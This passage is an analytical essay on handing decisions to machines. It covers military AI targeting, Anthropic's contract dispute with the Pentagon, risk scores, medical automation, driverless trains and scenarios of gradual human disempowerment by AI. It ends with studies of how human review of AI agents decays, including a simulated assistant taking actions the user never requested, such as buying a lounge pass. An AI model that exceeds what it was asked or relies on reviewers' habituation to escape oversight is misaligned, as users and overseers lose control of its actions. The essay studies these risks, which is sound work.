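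NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without publishing or announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor it. It adds that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems." The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements could both be true, because the Pentagon's reply is about the present and the chapter is about a possible future. The doctrine also gives AI a larger part in gathering and checking intelligence, so a commander may still make the final decision but base it on information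 that software has put together.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued it. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a project to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its leaders have since set near-term deadlines in an internal memo.

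### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. At the UN General Assembly in October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on rules, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

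A month later the convention's review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. The delegates instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

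Opponents of autonomous weapons doubt that a machine can tell a civilian from a fighter, or judge whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains another objection, that the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime. The programmer could not foresee the attack, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. One reply is that the commander is responsible for using an unpredictable weapon, just as an officer would be for firing a missile without checking where it will land.

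Supporters of autonomous weapons point to speed and to what their enemies are building. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has also argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. If tests proved him right, they would answer the worry that machines might not tell civilians from fighters. The International Committee of the Red Cross would still object, because it wants life-and-death decisions "never handed over to machines," according to a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Greater accuracy would not resolve that objection, which would apply even to a perfect machine.

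Some campaigners worry that autonomous weapons will become normal. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International called for negotiations "before these systems become entrenched in military practice." Twelve years of talks have kept the subject in the news but have not limited any weapon. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have already been deployed in some conflicts, though not widely. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a person was involved in a particular strike.

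### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

The dispute reached the American courts in 2026, after Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use." When Anthropic would not agree, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that Claude was by then so deeply embedded in military systems that the Pentagon kept using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

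According to the Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon argues that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. The Pentagon could accept everything Anthropic says about reliability and still insist that the choice belongs to officials who answer to an elected president. Anthropic could also refuse to sell those officials a product for a use it considers unsafe, while accepting that they command the armed forces.

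On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, threw out one designation as "illegal and baseless." She held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for its criticism, as reported in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its limits through Claude's training, so a defence system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop saboteurs, not a company that openly builds in safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported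 that Anthropic had challenged that ruling too.

Both courts ruled on how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses to help, not on whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Trump's June memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If agencies carry out that order, companies will no longer be able to use contracts to keep Claude or its competitors out of autonomous weapons.

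### Nuclear launch

Governments agree more on nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman writes that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but settled on one that left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites' warning. Petrov could not have ordered a launch himself, but his superiors would have had only minutes to act on his report.

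In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower because it doesn't mention the systems that warn leaders of an attack.

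Nuclear launch also shows that time pressure does not have to lead to automation. A missile fired from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes or less. But countries with their own missile submarines can retaliate after an attack, so they gain little by responding within seconds, and a mistaken launch would be one of the worst possible errors.

### Burgess's points and the judge's sentence

In a 1928 report to Illinois's parole board, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess compared 3,000 men the state had paroled on 21 facts, such as their work record and type of offence. He gave each man a point for every fact that put him in a group that broke parole less often than average. Of the men with at least 16 points, 1.5% broke parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer. Some of his categories now look like plain prejudice, such as "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well," which he listed under "social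 type," one of the 21 facts.

Illinois hired sociologists in the 1930s to calculate such predictions for its parole board, but the board still made the decisions. Most American courts and parole boards work in much the same way almost a century later. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult the COMPAS score but ruled that it could not determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required the score to come with warnings, including that the company that makes it keeps its method secret and that the score describes groups of offenders, not the individual.

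Critics also accuse these scores of racial bias. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of such white defendants. The company replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both can be true at once, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
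| Will reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| Rated high risk, and reoffend | 48 | 24 |
| Rated high risk, but don't reoffend | 16 | 8 |
| Chance that a high-risk rating is right | 75% | 75% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% (16 of 40) | 11% (8 of 70) |

The score catches 80% of future reoffenders in each group, and its high-risk ratings are equally reliable in both. But people who will not reoffend are three and a half times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in the other group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that an imperfect score cannot generally satisfy both ideas of fairness if the groups reoffend at different rates. Collecting more data will not end this dispute, because people disagree about which kind of fairness matters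 more. Judges' own predictions face the same trade-off, though judges don't publish their error rates.

A sentence also depends on more than risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But neither imprisonment nor reoffending clearly fell. One reason was that judges were more lenient with young offenders, whom the score rated as risky. A judge can reasonably think a 19-year-old is both more likely to reoffend and less to blame.

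From 2011, Kentucky judges had to consider a risk score when setting bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that they released slightly more defendants at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people steadily deferred more to machines.

Risk scores have more formal power in American federal prisons. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners earn credits for taking part in programmes. Those whose score puts them at minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison earlier, while others generally need a warden's approval. California's legislature voted to replace cash bail with risk assessments, but voters rejected the law in 2020. Bail companies, which would have lost their business, campaigned against it, and so did some civil rights groups that thought the scores unfair.

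### Formulas, heart traces and prescriptions

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgment with a simple statistical rule for predicting outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and parole violations. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. The statistical methods were clearly more accurate in nearly half of the studies, and the clinicians were in only eight.

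Meehl described the best argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But experts also make exceptions for many details that turn out not to matter. In Grove's data, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person.

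These results did not lead doctors to hand diagnosis over to formulas. Professional pride may be part of the reason, but each study tested only one narrow prediction. Someone still has to notice that a patient is ill, decide what to test for, explain the result and deal with whatever the formula left out.

Researchers began programming computers to read electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity, in the late 1950s. Machines now commonly print a suggested diagnosis at the top of the tracing, and a doctor is supposed to check it. For a long time, doctors had good reason to do so. Willems and colleagues tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (1991). The typical program classified 69.7% of cases correctly, compared with 76.3% for the typical cardiologist.

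The computer's printed suggestion still influences the result when a doctor has to sign off. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave tracings to 30 trainee doctors. When the computer's reading was wrong, the trainees gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time if they had seen it and 35% of the time if they hadn't. In a busy hospital, review could therefore become nominal, even though doctors formally make the decisions.

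Yet people have let automated defibrillators, which hang on the walls of airports and offices, make a life-or-death decision. The device analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is needed. Many models prevent the user from giving a shock if the device finds that none is needed, and some deliver the shock themselves. In a hospital, a cardiologist can usually review a heart tracing later, but a person who collapses in an airport would probably die waiting for one.

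Regulators have since allowed machines to make a few slower medical decisions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of a diabetic patient's eyes and diagnoses damage to the retina without a doctor reading the images. In the trial behind this decision, it detected 87% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The manufacturer carries malpractice insurance, so a patient who loses her sight after a wrong result can sue the company. The system is meant for ordinary clinics, which often have no eye specialist for it to displace.

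In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic can renew prescriptions for certain long-term medicines without a doctor's approval. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. A renewal is easier than a first prescription, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. If Utah later considers letting the system write first prescriptions, its lawmakers will have to decide whether a good record on renewals is enough evidence.

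### The driver who doesn't drive

Since 1968, trains on London's Victoria line have accelerated, braked and stopped at stations automatically. A member of staff sits in the cab, closes the doors and presses two buttons to start the train. The line opened without guards, so each train had only one member of staff on board from the start.

Other cities have removed that person too. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. London's own Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, though an attendant travels on each train. In 2012 Paris finished converting Line 1, which dates from 1900. By 2018 the world had over 1,000 km of fully automated metro lines, and passengers in dozens of cities rode them with little objection.

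Opposition from London's rail unions only partly explains why the city lacks driverless trains. French transport unions are strong too, but the Paris operator negotiated with them and found other work for its Line 1 drivers. Converting an old line is also expensive because it may need new signals, trains and platform-edge doors. London's narrow deep tunnels make it harder to evacuate a stranded train without staff on board. In 2020 the press obtained an internal Transport for London analysis that put the cost of conversion at about £7 billion and concluded that it was poor value. The government nevertheless made work on driverless trains a condition of its pandemic funding. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, argued that the trains would weaken the unions' hold on the city.

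Washington's metro had used automatic operation since 1976 but went back to manual driving after an accident in June 2009. A faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train, and the system drove another train into it, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The metro could switch to manual driving at once because every train still had an operator in the cab. It did not restore automatic operation on all its lines until 2025. By then, some trains had run under manual control for about 16 years, roughly a third of the time since 1976. This suggests that a move to automation can be reversed, even for many years.

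### Which features matter?

The table compares the cases on five features that might keep a decision in human hands.

| Decision | Who answers for it | Organised opposition | Victims | Do seconds matter? | Where the dispute reopens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles | Ship's captain | Little | Rare | Yes | Seldom anywhere |
| Attacking people | Commander | Campaigners and many states | Identifiable, but often far away | Sometimes | UN talks |
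| Nuclear launch | Head of government | Campaigners and many states | Potentially millions | Minutes do | Arms control meetings |
| Sentencing and parole | Judge or board | Lawyers and civil rights groups | Defendants and victims of later crimes | No | Appeals and elections |
| Diagnosis | Doctor | Medical profession | Individual patients | Usually not | Regulators and lawsuits |
| Driving a metro train | Driver and operator | Strong unions in London | Rare | In an emergency | Pay and funding talks |

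The need for speed only partly explains which decisions are automated. It helps explain missile defence and defibrillators, but Paris automated its trains even though human drivers were fast enough. No government has openly automated nuclear launch, even though its leaders might have only minutes to decide.

Organised workers can delay automation and make it more expensive, but an employer can also reach a deal with them, as happened in Paris. Airline pilots opposed the move to two-person crews and lost. They have so far kept the second pilot, but regulators also had safety reasons for not allowing airliners to fly with only one.

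It is hard to tell whether a named decision-maker or an identifiable victim does more to keep a decision in dispute, because the two usually occur together. A convicted man knows which judge sentenced him, and a patient knows which doctor treated her. One hint comes from IDx-DR, whose patients are just as identifiable as a doctor's but whose manufacturer answers for its errors. That may have made regulators and clinics more willing to accept it, but so may its good trial results and the shortage of eye specialists.

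The norm that humans should have authority over a decision could survive because a forum keeps reopening the question. Each time a defendant appeals against a risk score, a court has to explain again what the judge's job is. But the forum may be a result of the dispute rather than its cause. Diplomats began meeting in 2014 because people already objected to autonomous weapons. Hardly anyone objects to automatic lifts, so there is no comparable meeting about them.

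People have kept formal authority most consistently in the courts and over nuclear weapons. They have also kept it in sentencing, military targeting and the reading of heart tracings, while machines gave them more and more advice. It is harder to determine whether they still have as much influence. Virginia's judges clearly kept theirs, since they used their own judgment when sentencing young offenders. The trainee doctors often accepted the computer's reading when it was wrong. There is no comparable public evidence of how often commanders reject the software's targeting recommendations.

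Six decisions are too few to tell five explanations apart, especially when each was chosen because it had stayed in dispute. Metros would be a better test, since many cities use similar technology but have different unions, tunnels and laws. Researchers could compare old lines that cities converted with those they considered converting but did not, and record the actual or estimated cost of each conversion. If cities with strong unions were still more likely to keep drivers after allowing for cost, that would be much better evidence of the unions' influence than the contrast between London and Paris.

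## Can sensible single steps add up to a loss of control that nobody chose?

In the disputes over weapons, sentencing and driverless trains, opponents repeatedly make people consider whether the next step is a good idea. Considering each step may not be enough to protect human control, because people can have a good reason for every step and still regret where the steps lead.

### The man with the dial

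In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so the money always seems worth taking. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

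The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a circle. This could not happen with money alone, since anyone who prefers $500 to nothing and $1,000 to $500 also prefers $1,000 to nothing. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) points out that we can't chain the man's choices together like this. It also quotes Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another," for example when we eat one more bite or smoke one more cigarette. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) describes the general pattern, in which each act does insubstantial harm but repeating it does significant harm.

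In the version in Philosophy Etc (2011), the man can try all the settings once a week before deciding whether to go up. He therefore remembers what life was like at 0, and a shifting baseline doesn't explain his problem. Quinn thought the man should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. Philosophers still argue about whether that is rational, because when he gets there he will have to turn down an option he prefers to stopping.

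### Twenty housing officers

Suppose a town employs 20 officers to decide which families get subsidised flats. Every year software takes over another twentieth of the cases, one officer retires, and the town saves a further $50,000 a year by not replacing her. Nobody notices much difference between 20 officers and 19, or between 12 and 11. After 20 years the town saves $1 million a year and has nobody left who can decide a case. If the supplier then triples its price, the council may wish it had its officers back.

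Unlike the man with the dial, the town can go back, but going back gets harder. Suppose each officer can train one newcomer a year, who can then train others.

| Officers left | Yearly saving | Years needed to get back to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0 | 0 |
| 10 | $500,000 | 1 |
| 5 | $750,000 | 2 |
| 1 | $950,000 | 5 |
| 0 | $1 million | Impossible without outside trainers |

The last retirement saves the same $50,000 as the first, but it also leaves the town unable to train anyone. A council that looks only at next year's budget will miss this, but if it looked at the whole table, it might decide to stop at five officers, which is Quinn's solution.

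Another difference is that Quinn's man gets both the money and the pain, whereas in the town the council saves the money and the families lose someone who could listen to them.

### A town without trains

The economist Alfred Kahn described how a group can lose something that none of its members decided to give up. His example in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966) was the loss of passenger rail service in Ithaca, New York. The trains were the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather, but in good weather most travellers drove, flew or took the bus. The railway could not survive on bad-weather fares. Nobody had asked the residents whether they wanted to keep the trains, and together they might have paid enough to do so.

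The same could happen at the housing office. Families who apply online get an answer within an hour, while those who want to see an officer wait three weeks, so most apply online. If a desk with an officer costs $60,000 a year and only 200 families use it, it costs $300 per family, and closing it seems sensible. But if each of the town's 10,000 households would pay $8 a year to keep the desk available in case they needed it, the desk is worth $80,000 a year to them, which is more than it costs.

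If they would pay only $4, it was worth $40,000 and the council was right to close it. Small decisions lead to a bad result only if they leave out something people value, so anyone who blames small decisions for a bad result has to show what was left out.

### When one step makes the next one easier

Kahn's travellers each made the next traveller more likely to drive, though they did not set out to. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh examined how one decision can lead to another that many supporters of the first oppose. For example, registering guns makes it easier to confiscate them later, because the government then knows where they are. The table applies several of his mechanisms to the housing office.

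| Mechanism | At the housing office |
|---|---|
| Lower cost | The software already holds every family's records for ranking, so letting it assign flats only takes a change of settings |
| Changed attitudes | Councillors assume that ranking families by software must be acceptable, because the town already does it |
| Tolerance of small changes | Nobody comes to a meeting about raising the software's share of cases from 40% to 45% |
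| Changed political power | Each retirement leaves fewer officers to oppose the next step |
| Demands for equal treatment | Families waiting to see an officer ask why others get an answer within an hour |

Volokh regarded slippery slopes as a real possibility but not a certainty. Some of these mechanisms are fairly easy to check for. For example, the council could ask the supplier what the next step would cost with and without the previous one. Changed attitudes are harder to establish, and the experiments on habit did not show that people change their minds about what a machine may decide.

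A step can also make the next one less likely. After England's exam formula failed in 2020, the government did not try an improved version the following year.

### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to a whole society. It starts from the observation that governments, markets and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers who will follow orders, and a company needs staff and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

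Their argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including making decisions.
2. Companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so they come under pressure to replace them.
3. Workers earn a smaller share of income, and governments rely more on taxing the profits from AI.
4. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey orders lose much of their force. People still vote, but politicians depend on AI for advice and even to tell them what the law is.
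5. Institutions drift towards whatever makes them richer or more powerful, even when this is bad for people.

A strike could do less economic damage if labour received a smaller share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. At that share, a standard approximation in economics implies that withdrawing a tenth of all labour would cut output by about 6%. If labour's share fell to 6%, the same strike would cut output by only about 0.6%.

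People could lose control even if no AI system plots against anyone and each one does exactly what its owner asks. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

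Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would be an incomplete remedy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, because it would make people dependent on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. The income would protect them only as long as the government still had some reason to listen to them.

Their nearest real example is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from something like oil and so can give its citizens less attention. But Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work but can vote. These examples suggest that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while officials and soldiers are still human and the rest of the population still works. They can't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

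### When stopping alone is too expensive

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a similar process. They write that people could lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions," each of which saves time or money. AI first writes a company's emails and later runs its supply chain. Because its competitors do the same, business speeds up until the company needs still more AI to keep up. Meanwhile, its staff lose the skills they would need to take over again, and eventually switching off the AI would be like shutting down the power grid.

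Competition makes Quinn's solution harder to follow. The man in his example can stop at setting 50 and keep his $500,000, but a company that stops on its own may lose its customers to rivals that carry on. Its managers could foresee the result, dislike it and still take the next step. To stop without losing customers, they would need an agreement with their rivals or a law that applies to all of them.

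Hendrycks and colleagues spend only a few paragraphs on this process in a long paper on national security, and they don't measure how far it has gone. The housing office has no competitors, so it is freer to stop than they suggest companies are.

### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's answers and could revise their own. One risk was "loss of human agency," which includes people delegating key decisions to AI. The experts did not rate it among the five most severe, though 127 of them claimed expertise in it.

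On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something less tangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

One expert, citing gradual disempowerment, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of agency at 10% without new precautions and 5% with them. Another expected people to neglect the problem in the years when they could still prevent the worst outcomes. The experts disagreed about who should deal with it. One held users primarily responsible, while another blamed the developers, whose designs determine how much choice users keep.

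The survey is better suited to sudden disasters than to slow change, and its results are of little help in judging how likely a gradual loss of control is over several decades. Five years is a short time for such a loss to happen, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may find it easier to picture an attack than a gradual shift. Overreliance on AI, a related risk, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts named their top three concerns. Experts who agree to take part in such a survey may also be more worried than others.

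### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit's assume society would slide into disaster without resisting. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

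Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect, not only to what has happened. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity," before such AI exists. This conflict might stop the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, or send society in some other direction.

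Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and answered that companies profiting from AI could spend some of those profits on influencing politics and public opinion. They also discussed whether governments, markets and cultures could keep each other in check. Jedlička therefore slightly overstates his case when he says they leave opposition out, but he is right that they do not establish how strong it would be.

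Public resistance has worked before, as when English pupils got the exam formula withdrawn within days. But families who were refused flats one at a time over 20 years would find it harder to organise. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, protest also works best while institutions still need people, so a society that waits until harm is undeniable may have less power to respond.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that each step toward permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. People have handed over decisions in lending and content moderation, and Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show how little influence a person with formal authority can have. But no society has yet lost every realistic way of taking its decisions back from machines.

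### The case for letting machines decide

Many people affected by delegation are better off because of it. In Freddie Mac's test, for example, its program accepted far more borrowers than human underwriters did. Automation probably also helped cause the huge fall in airliner deaths. A passenger in danger has little reason to prefer a pilot's judgment to a computer's if the computer has better information.

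Delegating a decision can also give people more say over how they spend their time, even though they control fewer steps in the process. Someone who comes home at three in the morning can use an automatic lift without waking an operator. A family that gets an answer about a flat within an hour can start planning its move.

People have also taken decisions back from automated systems, as Washington's metro did when it returned to manual driving. Many changes were public, such as the rule that pilots must obey their collision-avoidance system. The hearings, votes and published rules are evidence against the claim that nobody chose delegation.

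Calling such changes deviance assumes that the old norm was right. The shuttle engineers in Vaughan's study could check their O-rings against a design. The norm that a person must decide on a loan often had no such basis, because for a long time there was no alternative. It also protected credit managers who refused applicants because they were retired. If programs had always decided on loans, few applicants would support giving the job to people who took longer and made more mistakes.

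Even permanent dependence doesn't have to mean a loss of control. Modern cities could not manage without electricity, yet governments still regulate the companies that supply it. The power grid comparison therefore helps both Hendrycks and his colleagues and the defenders of delegation.

This is a strong case for many particular delegations, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to undo them. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because the evidence mostly concerns one kind of decision at a time. A program can assess loans accurately while the bank loses all the staff who could take over from it. Unlike electricity, AI might also advise the government on how to regulate AI. Because relative disempowerment could come with rising incomes, greater prosperity would not prove that people were still in control.

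### Learning or erosion?

People may come to accept a machine's decisions because they have learned that it works, or because they have stopped comparing it with how decisions were made before. Three questions help to tell these two explanations apart.

**Would those affected have accepted the whole change at the start?** An airline passenger in 1930 might have refused to land in fog under a computer's control, but only because no computer could do it safely. A fair test therefore assumes that people at the start have today's evidence, including evidence of the drawbacks. If they would then agree, the later acceptance looks like learning. Habit is the more likely explanation if the only people who accept the result are those who lived through every small step. Quinn's man fails this test because, at setting 0 and knowing everything, he would refuse to go to 1,000.

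Before the next step, someone has to measure how well the software performs, including on what the old norm protected. The housing office might show that its software is fast and follows the rules without showing whether families with unusual problems still get a hearing. Comparing the software with the officers' actual decisions also helps, since the officers made mistakes too.

A council that has delegated decisions to an automated system may have the legal right to cancel the contract but no staff to do the work afterwards. To take the decisions back, it would have to hire and train people, buy new equipment and accept worse decisions while staff relearn the job. This difficulty doesn't prove that delegation was wrong, but it means that any later mistake will last longer.

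The table gives tentative answers for four real cases.

| Change | Acceptable at the start? | Measured? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots must obey the collision-avoidance system | Probably, given what crews can't see | Investigators compared the information available to crews and computers | Yes, by changing the rule, since pilots still fly the manoeuvre |
| Mortgage programs replace much human underwriting | Probably for many borrowers, but gains were uneven | Yes, though some of the best evidence comes from the seller | Slowly, because lenders would need many more underwriters |
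| Facebook lets software review more posts first | Unclear, since users had no say | Partly, but published figures conflict | Yes, if it pays for more reviewers |
| Claude Code stops asking users to approve each action | Probably for many users, since they can opt out | Yes, by the company that sells it | Yes, by changing a setting, but people may still not read the requests |

None of these cases is pure erosion, and none gets a clear "yes" to all three questions. The same question can also have different answers within one case. A programmer can turn approval requests back on in a few seconds, but may take much longer to get back into the habit of reading them.

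Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why being able to reverse a decision is not enough on its own. The government stopped using averaged income to claim debts, but the people who received false bills would hardly have accepted the scheme at the start.

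## How can creeping delegation be noticed and checked?

To distinguish learning from erosion, an organisation needs records of what its reviewers did at several dates. The choice of figures matters because some of the easiest to collect barely change while review becomes a formality.

### Why the override rate hardly moves

The override rate is the share of a machine's proposals that people reject. Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous. Its reviewers reject the dangerous actions they catch, plus 300 harmless ones, perhaps because they misread them. The table combines these invented numbers with two catch rates from Anthropic's test of Claude Code users, 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

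| | Reviewers catch 17% | Reviewers catch 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless actions refused | 300 | 300 |
| Override rate | 3.09% | 3.03% |
| Dangerous actions approved | 41.5 | 47.5 |

The counts include half an action because they are averages. About 70% of the protection has gone, but the override rate has dropped by only 0.06 percentage points. The number of refusals would typically vary by about 17 in either direction by chance, so a manager watching this figure could not tell a fall of six from chance.

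A large fall in the override rate is easy to see but hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The rise was larger between the first and last tenths, from 27.9% to 42.4%. Over the same months, approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

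They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review by the end. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation, though they acknowledge that the agents may have improved and that the study had no direct measure of code quality. I find the drop in comments weaker evidence than they do, because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

### Time, and decisions without a person

Very short review times are stronger evidence about the quality of review than long ones. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each medical claim, which is too short for anyone to assess one. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their early reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. That rise may reflect longer waits in a queue rather than more care, because the time was measured from when the agent submitted the change. Even a record of how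 long a file stayed open would not show whether the reviewer was reading it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend longer on more complex cases, a pattern that idle time is less likely to explain.

An organisation could also count the decisions made without human involvement. This shows how much it has formally delegated, but only if everyone counts in the same way, and the platforms reporting to the EU's moderation database do not. The count does not reliably measure how well people protect themselves in the decisions they still make.

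In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. Another group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

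The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, so about 39% of actions no longer reached the user. A manager who checked only those actions would have missed most of the ones users hadn't asked for. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133, and only 15 had run automatically.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

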